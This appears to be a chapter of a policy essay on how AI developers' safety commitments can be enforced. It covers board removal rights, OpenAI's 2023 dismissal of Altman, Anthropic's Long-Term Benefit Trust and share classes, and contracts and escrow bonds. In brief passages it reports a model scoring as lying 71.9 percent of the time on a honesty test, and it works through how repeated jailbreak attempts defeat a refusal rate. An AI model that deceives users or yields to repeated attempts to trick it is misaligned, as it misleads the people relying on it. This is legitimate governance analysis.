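Ferejohn found that removal rights are also weaker when the principals want different things. If each voter judges a politician only by what that voter gets, the politician can play voters off against one another and give them very little. Voters do better if they agree on a common measure of performance. An AI developer's investors, customers and nonprofit parent have no such measure.

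### When dismissal is worth the upheaval

Ferejohn's voters lose nothing by carrying out their threat, because the election takes place anyway and the challenger is as good as the incumbent. A board that dismisses a chief executive has more to lose. Let I be the incumbent's value to the principal, N the value of the best available replacement, and U the cost of the upheaval. Dismissal pays only if

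N − U > I

Suppose the incumbent is worth 100 and a more careful replacement would be worth 115. The board gains 5 from the dismissal if the upheaval destroys 10 in value, but loses 25 if it destroys 40. In the second case, the incumbent can neglect safety until his value falls to 75 before the board has reason to replace him. These values include whatever the principal cares about, so a nonprofit might give safety far more weight than profit.

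Executives can increase U. In *Management Entrenchment* (1989), the economists Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny showed that managers can protect themselves by choosing investments that are worth more under their own management than under anyone else's. At an AI developer, executives' close personal ties to investors or leading researchers could have the same effect.

Boards seem to treat dismissing a chief executive as very costly. Lucian Taylor's *Why Are CEOs Rarely Fired?* (2010) reports that the large US companies he studied dismissed about 2 percent of their chief executives a year, which gives an executive about an 18 percent chance of being dismissed within ten years. In Taylor's model, boards learn gradually how able their chief executive is. The model matches the low dismissal rate only if the average board acts as if replacing the chief executive would cost shareholders at least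 $200 million. Taylor attributes most of this apparent cost to entrenchment and estimates that shareholder value would rise by 3 percent without it.

The 2 percent figure covers only departures that researchers could identify as forced. Jenter and Lewellen (2021), in *Performance-Induced CEO Turnover*, estimated that 38 to 55 percent of departures would not have happened if the company had performed well. Poor financial results therefore put an executive's job at greater risk than the number of open dismissals suggests.

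A broken safety commitment may not hurt financial results for years, if ever. Boeing's board dismissed its chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, in December 2019, almost 14 months after the first of two 737 MAX crashes that killed 346 people. By then regulators had kept the aircraft grounded for nine months, so the board also had strong financial reasons to act. Investors in an AI developer that skips tests and keeps growing have no such financial reason to replace its leaders.

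### Regulators who can remove bankers

US bank regulators can remove a banker without waiting for the board. Under 12 U.S.C. 1818(e), they must establish misconduct, a resulting harm or benefit, and a culpable state of mind. The misconduct can be a breach of the law, of a regulator's order or of a written agreement with the regulator, an unsafe practice, or a breach of the banker's duty to the bank. The result must be an actual or likely loss to the bank, harm to depositors' interests, or a benefit to the banker. The banker must also have acted dishonestly or shown "willful or continuing disregard" for the bank's safety.

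The banker can demand a hearing and later appeal to a court, but the regulator can suspend them in the meantime if the bank or its depositors need protection. A final order generally bars the banker from the whole industry.

This power avoids two weaknesses of a board's removal right. The regulator suffers little from the upheaval of a removal, and the banker cannot simply move to a competitor. In Ferejohn's terms, the industry-wide bar makes keeping the job worth more.

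Regulators can be slow to use this power, though. John Stumpf resigned as chief executive of Wells Fargo in October 2016, after the bank admitted that employees had opened accounts without customers' permission. His regulator didn't announce a lifetime ban and a $17.5 million penalty until January 2020, when the ban could only punish him and warn others.

No US agency has a comparable power to remove an AI developer's executives for breaking a safety commitment. If Congress created a similar power, the agency could remove an executive who ignored repeated warnings, but probably not one whose staff sincerely tried to contain a model and failed. The most important ground to include would be breach of a written agreement, because the agency might then be able to remove executives for disregarding their company's safety framework.

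### The dismissal of Sam Altman

On November 17, 2023, four of the six directors of OpenAI's nonprofit dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. The other two directors were Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The four had the legal right to dismiss him. The nonprofit controlled the business, and its directors had no duty to increase shareholders' profits, as TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* explains.

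They could not make the decision last. Microsoft, which had invested about $13 billion in OpenAI but had no seat on the board, offered to hire Altman and any colleagues who followed him. *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026) reports that nearly all of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. Ilya Sutskever, one of the four directors, signed the employees' letter and said he regretted his part in the dismissal. Altman returned after five days, and of the four directors who had removed him, only Adam D'Angelo stayed on the board.

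Every term of the condition worked against the board. The upheaval threatened a company that investors valued at more than $80 billion. The board had no replacement whom the staff would accept, and it went through two interim chief executives in three days. Altman had an attractive job waiting at Microsoft, so he lost little by being dismissed. Employees also had money at stake, because they owned equity and expected a chance to sell some of it.

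OpenAI's nonprofit board might have accepted even the loss of the company. Helen Toner, one of the four directors who voted to remove Sam Altman, reportedly told OpenAI's executives that the company's destruction could be consistent with the mission. But the board could not stop the staff from following Altman to Microsoft, where they would have continued much the same research without a nonprofit overseeing them.

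The board's method may have made the upheaval worse. According to OpenAI's March 2024 summary of an outside law firm's review, the board acted within its discretion but moved quickly, gave key stakeholders no advance notice and did not let Altman answer its concerns. A longer process could have produced a stronger case and a better successor, but it would also have given Altman time to organize his supporters. Governor-General Kerr had a similar fear that if he warned Prime Minister Whitlam, Whitlam would have him dismissed first.

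Whether the dismissal could have succeeded is still debatable. In an online discussion below Stein-Perlman's *Maybe Anthropic’s Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* (2024), one commenter argued that it might have worked in slightly different circumstances, since prediction markets put the chance of Altman's quick return below 50 percent for much of the crisis. Another replied that those odds reflected only the bettors' ignorance. The second commenter is right that the odds can't settle the question, because facts the bettors couldn't see, such as Microsoft's willingness to hire the staff, may already have decided the outcome.

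It is also unclear how much the dismissal was about safety. In its summary of the review, OpenAI attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust and said it did not arise from concerns about product safety. Toner said in May 2024 that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes, so directors could not judge how well those processes worked. If her account is accurate, the directors used their removal right because they could not find out whether the company was keeping its commitments.

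### OpenAI's two boards

Since the 2025 reorganization, the OpenAI Foundation has had the sole right to appoint the directors of the business, and it can remove them. To dismiss a chief executive, it would ask those directors to act and replace them if they refused.

The same people largely control both steps. According to the *OpenAI Report Card*, nine of the Foundation's 11 directors, including Altman, also sit on the board of the business. If removal takes a simple majority of the Foundation's board, the two independent members, Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano, would need votes from at least four directors who serve on both boards. Those directors would be voting to remove themselves or people they work with.

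The advantage of the overlap is that the Foundation's directors know more about the business than complete outsiders would. But a removal right is meant for cases where the principal has lost confidence in the people running the company, and here most of the Foundation's directors are among those people.

Christiano's appointment in September 2026 did little to change the voting. OpenAI's agreement with California required the Foundation to add, within a year, a director who does not serve on the business's board, and his appointment met the deadline about six weeks early. The *OpenAI Report Card* calls this the bare minimum. In July, the Foundation had appointed two finance executives, David Vélez and Robin Vince, to both boards. Christiano has publicly expressed doubts about OpenAI's safety, so his resignation could embarrass the company more than his vote could.

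Business ties could make some directors still more reluctant to remove Altman. The same critics point out that Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, runs Sierra, an OpenAI partner, and that D'Angelo owns shares in Cerebras, which signed a $20 billion contract with OpenAI about two months after the agreement with California. A principal who wants an independent judgment of the chief executive would prefer directors without such ties, though the ties don't show that either man has put his own interests first.

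Jesse Fried, a law professor at Harvard, told Gioino that Altman had selected the current board himself. That is an overstatement, because one current director, D'Angelo, was among those who dismissed Altman. Fried also thinks the directors are no more constrained than their predecessors were in 2023. He doesn't expect them to do anything drastic soon, but argues that a governance structure has to work for decades, under successors who are not yet known.

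### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic gave its removal right to a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who helped design the arrangement as the company's outside lawyers, describe it in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). The Trust holds a special share class, Class T stock, which lets it elect some of Anthropic's directors. It would begin with one of five seats and gain a second and a third, either as time passed or as the company raised more money. Anthropic said in 2023 that the Trust would elect a majority within four years in any event, and that it could remove the directors it elected.

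The trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic. The company chose the first five, including Christiano, after a year-long search. The trustees would choose later members themselves after consulting the company. Each serves a one-year term. The trustees can ask Anthropic for any information reasonably suited to their purpose, though the company can refuse in some cases, such as to protect customers' confidential information. The Trust also receives advance notice of certain major actions.

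In May 2024 the Trust elected its first director, Jay Kreps, who runs a software company. It later elected Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix. There is no public record of the Trust removing anyone.

The Trust cannot dismiss Anthropic's chief executive itself. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that the Trust can act only through the directors it elects and removes. Those directors would have to vote Dario Amodei out, and if they refused, the trustees could replace them with others who would. This gives the Trust influence without involving it in management, but the extra step also gives the chief executive time to organize a defense.

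An ordinary trust has beneficiaries who can sue if the trustees neglect their duty. Anthropic's is a purpose trust, which exists to serve an aim and has no particular beneficiaries, so someone else needs the right to enforce it. Morley and colleagues say that the company can enforce it, as can groups of stockholders who have held a large enough stake for long enough. Members of the public cannot, although the Trust exists partly for their benefit. The company and its investors might sue trustees who went too far, but they have much less reason to sue trustees who did nothing.

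The 2023 design also let others change the Trust's powers. The trustees could agree to changes with the stockholders, or with the directors until the Trust gained the right to elect a majority of the board. A supermajority of stockholders could also make changes without the trustees' consent, and the required share would grow over time. Anthropic called this a "failsafe" for an experiment that might go wrong. Neither the company nor its lawyers gave the percentages at the time, and those percentages largely determined how much the Trust could do against investors' wishes.

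### The lesson drawn from Ben & Jerry's

Fried and Reiter (2026) think an override of this kind makes a mission guardian more useful. In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, they argue that guardians whom investors cannot remove tend to harm investors and defeat their own purpose.

The main case is the ice cream company Ben & Jerry's. When the consumer goods group Unilever bought the company in 2000, it agreed to a board of independent directors who would choose their own successors and could override Unilever to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021, these directors announced that Ben & Jerry's would not renew its Israeli manufacturer's license, because they objected to sales in the occupied Palestinian territories. Unilever had opposed the decision. Boycotts and lawsuits followed, and US states sold almost $1 billion of pension fund holdings in Unilever.

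In 2022, Unilever overrode Ben & Jerry's directors and gave the Israeli licensee permanent rights to sell the brand's ice cream in Israel and the territories, which the directors had tried to prevent. Unilever later spun off its ice cream businesses.

Gioino reports that Unilever lost $20 billion to $26 billion in market value in the months after the announcement. The dispute can't account for all of that loss. Unilever warned investors about rising costs in the same week, and its shares fell sharply in January 2022 after news of its unpopular bid for another company's consumer health business.

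Fried and Reiter see the same pattern at OpenAI, where the directors who dismissed Altman lost their seats and he kept his job. Several prominent safety researchers left in the following months, including Jan Leike, who wrote that safety had taken "a backseat to shiny products". Fried says that the directors "achieved the exact opposite of their mission, as they saw it". He considers Anthropic's design better because guardians who fear removal will back down before a dispute leads to it.

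The evidence on removal rights is thin. By one count, only three companies have ever combined profit-seeking investors with guardians who can override them, and the third, Anthropic, had not yet faced a comparable conflict. The OpenAI case is relevant only to the extent that the board dismissed Altman over safety. It is also impossible to tell whether Leike and his colleagues would have stayed if the board had done nothing.

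Another explanation for the two failures is that others controlled what the guardians needed. Nobody could easily remove the guardians at either company, but they lost anyway because Unilever could dispose of the Israeli business and OpenAI's staff could take their skills to Microsoft. A formal override would probably have ended both disputes sooner and at less cost to investors, but mostly by persuading the guardians not to start them. Ben & Jerry's directors would then have renewed a license they objected to. They would have preferred that to a permanent license, but it would hardly have advanced the mission.

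### Whether an override leaves the Trust powerless

Zach Stein-Perlman, who wrote the blog AI Lab Watch, drew the opposite conclusion from Anthropic's failsafe. He argued in 2024 that the trustees may never dare to displease investors who can abolish the Trust's powers. A few large investors, perhaps Amazon and Google, might together have held enough shares to reach the required supermajority. He asked Anthropic to publish the trust agreement and suspected that it had not done so because the details would look weak.

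One commenter objected that "powerless" went too far. He considered a body powerless only if its opponents can trivially stop it, for instance by a simple majority vote, and he put the chance of that at less than 5 percent. Another suggested that Anthropic might have kept the details quiet because the terms were strong and could worry investors.

Fried and Stein-Perlman agree that the threat of an override would restrain the trustees, but disagree about how early it would do so. Suppose overriding the Trust would cost investors $3 billion in bad publicity, departing staff and the work of gathering votes. If a delayed release costs them $1 billion a month, the Trust can insist on a delay of up to three months before an override becomes worthwhile. If two investors hold enough votes and don't mind the publicity, an override might cost them only $100 million, and the Trust could insist on a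 delay of only about three days.

The higher the threshold for an override, the less stockholder support the Trust needs. Stockholders with just over 25 percent of the votes can block an override that requires 75 percent, and just over 10 percent is enough if it requires 90 percent.

Even a high threshold may fail to protect the Trust when it is most needed. Anthropic said in 2023 that it expected the Trust to deal mainly with extreme events and to stay out of ordinary business. In an extreme event, the safe choice could be to withhold the company's best model for a year or more. That would cost investors far more than a short delay, so they would be more willing to accept the downsides of an override. Stein-Perlman has the better argument here. But a trust that can win moderate delays still has real power, as Fried argues, and those delays are often long enough for testing.

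### Who can overrule the Trust now

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on November 19, 2026, and the terms of the offering changed the balance that both arguments had assumed. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), its registration document for the offering, the Trust generally elects and removes a majority of the authorized directors through its Class T stock. A new Class F share, held by a company owned by seven of Anthropic's founders, carries 50.1 percent of the votes on general matters, including the election of the remaining directors.

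Ordinary investors therefore have at most 49.9 percent of the general votes together, as Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* points out. Without the founders, they cannot reach a simple majority on those matters, let alone a supermajority. Amazon and Google have even less influence, because the Class N shares Anthropic issues to strategic partners generally don't vote. This removes most of Stein-Perlman's original worry about two large investors, but also much of the discipline that Fried valued.

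However, the Class T stock has separate conditions for amendment. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi concludes from a close reading of the filing that the founders can overrule the Trust if employees join them. Employees other than the founders receive Class E stock, which carries votes only on certain matters. According to thezvi, how many of these votes an employee has depends almost entirely on how many shares they have pledged to charity.

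If thezvi is right, the power to override the Trust has passed to the people it is supposed to oversee. Each founder has one vote on how to use the Class F share. Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* notes that any four of the seven can normally decide, although Libnanews' *Anthropic* reports that some decisions require more. If the trustees lost confidence in Dario Amodei and told their directors to dismiss him, he and his sister Daniela, the company's president, would need two more founders to win an ordinary vote. They would then need the employees' support. OpenAI's staff had to threaten to resign to bring Altman back, but Anthropic's could vote with the founders to strip the Trust of its power.

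The employees might use that vote differently. Those with the most Class E votes have promised much of their stock to charity, so they have less personal wealth at stake than OpenAI's staff had in 2023. They may still want the shares to be worth as much as possible when the charities get them. The founders have made a similar promise. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* reports that Anthropic's leaders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity.

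The arrangement protects the Trust fairly well when the Trust sides with the founders against investors who want faster growth, but much less when the founders want to break a safety commitment. In that case, the outcome could depend on how the employees vote. Fried may still be right that an override restrains guardians, but here the restraint would favor management.

If fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 consecutive days, Anthropic begins a 450-day period, after which it takes back the Class F share without payment and the founders' control ends. The employees' Class E stock expires at the same time, according to thezvi, while the Trust keeps its right to elect the board majority. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that the directors will then serve staggered three-year terms, which make a hostile takeover slower. The founders and employees could no longer overrule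 the Trust together, as they can now, and holders of ordinary shares would elect the other directors.

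## Contracts: turning a published promise into an enforceable one

Trusts and safety committees are part of a developer's own structure, which its founders, directors or shareholders can often change. A contract gives an outsider a right that the developer cannot cancel alone. If a customer or a state gave a developer something in return for a promise to hold back a model until it passed certain tests, that customer or state could sue if the developer released the model early. Developers have published many promises of this kind, but rarely in a form that gives anyone the right to enforce them.

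### Why a published framework is rarely a contract

In English and American law, a contract normally needs an offer, an acceptance and an exchange in which each side gives or promises something. A safety framework on a company's website usually contains only the promise. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement prompted by the British government's interest in such policies, described the company's framework as protocols that "we are unilaterally adopting", and nobody had accepted the promise or given anything in return.

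A promise to the public can sometimes become a contract. In the 1890s, an English company advertised £100 to anyone who caught influenza after using its "smoke ball" as directed, and claimed to have deposited £1,000 with a bank to show its sincerity. Louisa Carlill used the ball, caught influenza and won her £100 in *Carlill v Carbolic Smoke Ball Company* (1893). The company had told readers what to do and what they would get, and the judges took the deposit as a sign that it meant the offer. A developer publishing a safety framework does not ask readers to do anything or offer them money.

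The right to amend is a further obstacle, because a court may well find that a company promised nothing if it can withdraw the promise whenever it likes.

American courts sometimes enforce a promise that was given for nothing in return if someone reasonably relied on it and lost by doing so. Suppose a researcher turned down a better-paid job to join a developer because of its pledge to pause. She would have to show that it was reasonable to rely on a document that the developer had reserved the right to change. Even if she won, the court would more likely award her the lost pay than order a pause.

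### What Anthropic pledged about pausing

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy shows how much a developer can change by amendment. In the first version, Anthropic (2023) set out safety levels that matched dangerous capabilities with required protections. It committed to pause training or delay releases whenever its models advanced faster than its ability to protect them, and to manage its finances so that it could afford to do so. It also said that even if other companies' models posed a catastrophic risk, that would not make it acceptable for Anthropic's models to pose one. The company could imagine substantially loosening the policy only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state being about to cause a global catastrophe.

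The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* kept the pledge to pause, but a footnote now allowed the company to lower its required safeguards if a competitor was about to pass a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the risk and press the US government to regulate.

The May 2025 revision also narrowed the security standard for the next safety level. Anthropic no longer had to protect its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from employees with access to the systems that process them. It reasoned that few employees could steal the weights and that the main dangers at this level didn't depend on theft. That may be right, but the company eased the standard just before it had to meet it, putting the new level of protection into effect that same month.

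Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on February 24, 2026, removed the general pledge to pause. It separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says the company cannot commit to doing the latter on its own. It describes its targets for better security and safeguards as public goals and "not hard commitments". In return, it promises new disclosures, including a report on the risks of the company's models every three to six months.

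Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving models that could compress two years of AI progress into one. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, it will delay until its own protections match theirs. Neither promise applies in a close race if even one competitor is careless.

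Anthropic's reason is that if it paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and it would lose its ability to do safety research. Gallagher reports in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told TIME that competitors were "blazing ahead". The company has kept revising the policy since, with version 3.1 taking effect on April 2 and version 3.4 on July 8.

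### The pressure to find nothing dangerous

Holden Karnofsky led the rewrite. He had helped METR develop the idea of such policies in 2023 and joined Anthropic in January 2025. He is married to its president, Daniela Amodei, so he has a large personal stake in the company, but his account is unusually frank.

Karnofsky writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that declaring a model to have crossed one of the upper thresholds would have forced Anthropic to slow down or pause alone, which could have done it extreme damage. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities". He does not think the company made any unreasonable calls, but he expects its risk reports to be more honest now that a bad finding no longer has such heavy consequences. GovAI, an AI policy research group, lists this incentive in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* as one of the company's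 two main justifications for the change.

Karnofsky also thinks the old policy worked in some ways without any legal force. Anthropic made its models much harder to trick into helping with biological and chemical weapons, which took cooperation from many busy teams, and he doubts it would have managed this without a public goal. But the policy's upper levels seemed to require protecting models from state-backed thieves, possibly within two years, and he saw no plausible way to do that without a pause that might last years.

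Critics answered Karnofsky in the comments on the LessWrong forum's copy of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. One argued that a company has not committed to pausing if it can change the commitment at any time, and said that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy did bind the company. Another wrote that people had made career decisions because of the pledge. Karnofsky replied that he had seen few specifics about who promised what to whom. In the post, though, he accepts that the policy easily gave the impression of a binding commitment and that Anthropic is responsible for that.

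The text always allowed revision, as he says, and a court would probably give it more weight than employees' assurances. But the critics are right that the change went beyond adjusting details. Gallagher cites Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht, who predicted in July 2024 that companies would discard these policies once they became inconvenient.

Karnofsky's account is also good evidence against letting a developer decide whether its own safety commitments have been triggered. The executives who had to judge whether a model was dangerous worked for the company that would face the consequences if they said yes. Removing those consequences reduces the pressure on them, but it also means that a finding of danger changes much less. A contract could have kept the consequences and assigned the decision to someone outside the company.

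### Terms that nobody can settle in advance

Even a willing developer and a careful principal cannot write a contract that covers every situation. Some events are too hard to foresee or describe, and others are visible to both parties but impossible to prove in court. Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart built a theory on this problem in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (1986). When something happens that the contract doesn't cover, whoever owns the asset decides how to use it, a right they call residual control.

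Residual control affects what people do beforehand. Suppose a hospital group could spend $60 million adapting its systems to an AI model and get $100 million in benefits, provided that the developer maintains a safeguard nobody thought to put in the contract. Once the group has spent the money, the developer can threaten to drop the safeguard unless the group pays more. If the two sides split the $100 million evenly, the group gets $50 million and loses $10 million overall. Expecting this, the group doesn't invest, and the project's $40 million net gain is lost.

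Now suppose the hospitals have the right to keep running a fixed copy of the model, which would be worth $80 million to them without the developer's help. They then bargain only over the remaining $20 million. If they give up half of that, they still keep $90 million, so they invest. The developer's share falls from $50 million to $10 million, which gives it less reason to improve the model. In the theory, control should go to the party whose investment matters more.

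Hart and John Moore extended the argument to larger groups in *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm* (1990), in which an owner's power comes from being able to exclude others from the asset. AI developers own the models, the test systems and the records. An outside evaluator may spend months building tests for one company's models, but the tests are worth little if the company withdraws access.

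### Who decides what "adequate safeguards" means

Suppose a developer agrees with a state not to release a model without adequate safeguards against cyberattacks. Six months later, someone discovers a new way to trick models into giving forbidden help. If the contract doesn't name someone to decide whether the safeguards are still adequate, the developer decides, because it controls the release. The state can sue afterwards, but much of the evidence it needs would be in the developer's files.

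Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, the chief executive and an employee called the Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether safeguards met the standard. One of them would also resolve any unintentional ambiguity in the policy. The 2026 version requires a "strong argument" instead of listing required controls, and the same two people judge the company's risk reports. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve a report if Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other companies' models already pose.

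A dispute over OpenAI's safety framework illustrates this control. Gallagher reports that OpenAI rated its GPT-5.3-Codex model High for cyber capability in February 2026 but did not clearly apply the safeguards against misaligned behavior that its framework attached to that rating. OpenAI called the wording "ambiguous" and said it had meant those safeguards only for models that could also act on their own for long periods. Two outside analysts, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, found the wording clear, but no independent body could settle the matter before the release.

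A breach is easier to prove when the promise sets a numerical limit, but the parties can still disagree about how the limit applies. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, said it would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. According to Gallagher, a week later it released a coding model that lied 71.9 percent of the time, and xAI argued that the limit didn't apply to coding models. A contract would have to state which models the limit covers and who runs the test.

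A contract's numerical threshold may also measure the wrong thing. Astra's refusal rate of 91.5 percent would meet a minimum of 90 percent. But if each attempt to trick it has an independent 8.5 percent chance of success, an attacker who tries 20 times has an 83 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

When the evidence is unclear, a contract's effect may depend on who bears the burden of proof. Karnofsky reports that Anthropic strengthened its protections in May 2025 because it could no longer show that the risk from biological and chemical weapons was low. More than nine months later, despite a large controlled trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Throughout that period, a contract that forbids release until an evaluator is satisfied that a model is safe would have blocked a less protected model, while one that permits release until an evaluator proves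 danger would have allowed it.

The parties can also transfer some of the residual control by naming an outsider to make the decision. Anthropic's 2026 policy recommends this for the industry, suggesting that third parties should eventually determine which developers must argue that their systems are safe and whether their arguments are adequate.

### What a court could award

The usual remedy for breach of contract is damages, which are meant to put the victim where it would have been if the other side had kept its word. Damages work badly when a developer neglects safety work. If a developer promises a bank 30 days of testing, does 10 and nothing goes wrong, the bank has lost little that it can prove. If something does go wrong, the bank has to show that the missing 20 days would have prevented it. Software contracts also commonly cap the supplier's liability, often at about a year's fees,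 so a bank that pays $5 million a year might recover only $5 million after losing $500 million.

A court can instead order a company to do what it promised, but judges dislike orders they would have to keep supervising. In 1997, Britain's highest court refused to make a supermarket chain reopen a loss-making store it had promised to keep open, partly because the parties might have kept returning to court to argue over whether it was running the store properly. A judge would have similar trouble with an order to test AI models adequately. An order not to release a model until a named evaluator delivers its report is much easier to supervise, since anyone can see whether the model is on sale.

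The parties can also agree on damages in advance, so that nobody has to prove the loss. American courts generally enforce the agreed sum if it is a reasonable estimate of the harm, but not if it is a penalty. This rule limits how well agreed damages can deter a breach. If a breach would cost one customer $5 million but deterring it would take $1 billion, the customer probably couldn't collect the $1 billion.

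### A bond with an objective trigger

A principal is in a stronger position if it holds the developer's money in advance than if it has to collect it after a breach. In *Credible Commitments: Using Hostages to Support Exchange* (1983), the economist Oliver Williamson compared this kind of security to the hostages that kings once exchanged. A company gives the other side a reason to trust it by handing over something valuable that it will lose if it breaks its word.

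However, the other side may be tempted to keep the hostage. In Williamson's example, a king who loves two daughters equally should offer the less attractive one, because her captor has less reason to keep her. The best security is therefore worth a lot to the giver but little to the holder.

Suppose a developer agrees with California to give an outside evaluator 30 days with each new model before releasing it. The developer deposits $2 billion in an escrow account at a bank it has no other business with. The agreement sets out the tests and identifies the model by a digital fingerprint, a code that changes if anyone alters the model's files. After 30 days, the evaluator signs a certificate that it ran those tests on the model with that fingerprint, and the bank returns the deposit when it receives the certificate. If the model goes on sale before then, the bank pays the $2 billion into a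 fund for victims of AI accidents.

The bank only compares a certificate with a release date, much as banks check shipping documents before paying an exporter, so it doesn't have to judge whether the model is safe. California doesn't receive the forfeited money, so it gains nothing by disputing a valid certificate. The evaluator earns the same fee whatever the tests show.

A public release is hard to hide, so the chance of losing the $2 billion deposit might be 95 percent. The bond would deter violations worth up to $1.9 billion to the developer. The $1.2 billion fine in the earlier example, with a 20 percent chance of punishment, would deter violations worth up to $240 million. If the developer pays 9 percent to borrow the money and earns 4 percent on the deposit, the bond costs it $100 million a year. But if it expected to gain $3 billion by releasing the model a month early, it would still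 do so and lose the deposit.

This bond guarantees only that the tests take place, not that they are good or that the developer responds to the results. It wouldn't have stopped the attack on Hugging Face, which came from an internal test. The parties also have to define what counts as a new model. Gallagher describes how Google was asked in February 2026 about risk tests for an upgraded version of its Deep Think system and replied that the upgrade ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro. A week later Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro, which suggested to Gallagher that the upgrade had used an unannounced model. An evaluator would need continuing access to check the fingerprint of the model customers actually use.

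Since 1977, US federal law has required coal mining companies to post bonds guaranteeing that they will restore the land they mine. Regulators can release up to 60 percent of a bond once a company has refilled and regraded the site. But some states accepted large companies' own promises to pay instead of outside security, and several of those companies went bankrupt in 2015 and 2016. An AI developer's bond should therefore be cash or another institution's guarantee, not its own promise or shares.

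A court might treat the loss of a large deposit as a penalty and refuse to enforce it. A legislature could reduce that risk by requiring the deposit.

### What California and Delaware obtained from OpenAI

The 2025 agreement between OpenAI's nonprofit and California comes closer to an enforceable safety contract than any published framework. Under the California Attorney General's memorandum, the state agreed not to object to OpenAI's reorganization, and in exchange OpenAI accepted conditions that include its safety committee's approval rights. Neither side can end the agreement without the other's written consent, and both accept the authority of the Superior Court in San Francisco over disputes. OpenAI can't drop these conditions by approving a new policy, as Anthropic's board could with its pledge to pause.

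The agreement has gaps, though. It sets no sum for a breach, so California would have to prove a loss or ask for a court order. The nonprofit is a party but the business isn't, although many terms concern what the business will do. Some terms are also too vague to enforce easily. For example, OpenAI agrees to keep taking "measures to mitigate risks to teens and others" but names none. The nonprofit controls the business only as long as it holds a special class of shares, and the nonprofit's own board decides whether to give them up.

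OpenAI also agreed that the business would publish the OpenAI Charter and use its principles. In the Charter, OpenAI promises to stop competing with and start helping a safety-conscious project that comes close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI does. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) welcomes this but argues that the promise would have to be in the business's certificate of incorporation to bind it legally, and it isn't.

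Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, instead issued a statement that she did not object to the reorganization, with OpenAI's commitments as a condition. According to the Delaware Department of Justice, she had reviewed the plan for more than a year with her own lawyers and financial adviser. OpenAI had first proposed to end the nonprofit's oversight of the business, but changed course after both attorneys general became involved.

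Much of that influence came from Jennings and Bonta's power in 2025 to refuse the consent OpenAI wanted. Now that they have given it, they have to persuade a court that OpenAI broke a condition or misled them. California left itself some room to act by basing its decision on OpenAI's information being accurate and reserving all its rights.

### Who may sue

Normally only the parties to a contract can enforce it. An outsider can do so if the parties intended to give them that right, but courts rarely find that intention in a company's agreement with a government. In 2011, the US Supreme Court held that public health facilities could not sue drug makers for charging them more than the makers' agreements with the federal government allowed. California's agreement with OpenAI also states that its terms apply only to the parties, so someone harmed by an OpenAI model probably could not enforce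 it.

Charity law has a similar limit. Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, which in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity". The right to sue on their behalf therefore belongs largely to an elected official in a state of about one million people.

Donors to a charity usually can't sue over how it uses their money, but Elon Musk's case against OpenAI reached trial in 2026. He had given OpenAI about $38 million in its early years. In 2024 he sued the company, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, claiming that they had promised to run OpenAI as a charity for the public's benefit and had then turned it into a business for private gain. No signed contract set out that promise. The claims at trial were that OpenAI's leaders had broken a charitable trust and unjustly enriched themselves.

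Musk lost because the jury in Oakland, California, found in May 2026 that he had sued after the legal time limits on his claims ran out. The judge accepted the finding, and Musk said he would appeal. The verdict did not settle whether the founders' assurances had created a trust that a donor could enforce.

Time limits on lawsuits are a particular problem when a developer abandons a promise gradually. OpenAI set up its first for-profit company in 2019, took a large investment from Microsoft that year and became steadily more commercial afterwards. A donor who sues at the first step may not have much of a claim yet, but waiting for clear proof may mean missing the deadline. A contract that requires the developer to certify each year that it has kept a specific promise would help, because each false certificate could be a new breach with its own time limit.

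### Customers, investors, suppliers and insurers

A large customer could fairly easily make a framework contractually binding by requiring the developer to follow the version in force when they signed, regardless of later amendments. If a bank had signed with Anthropic on those terms in January 2026, it could have enforced the old pledge to pause for as long as the contract lasted. But the bank would have had little reason to do so, since a pause would have delayed the product it was paying for.

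Anthropic's 2023 policy required its agreements with companies that distribute its models to bind them to the same safety measures as Anthropic, or similar ones. Those distributors could ask Anthropic to bind itself to its safety measures by contract in return, and the largest, such as Amazon, have the bargaining power to get that commitment.

Amazon also supplies computing power, so it could act faster than any court by cutting off a developer that broke its commitments. But suspending Anthropic would reduce the value of Amazon's own stake in the company. Amazon would also lose the income from Anthropic's long-term spending agreement during the suspension, which is about $1 billion a month if Anthropic spreads the payments evenly.

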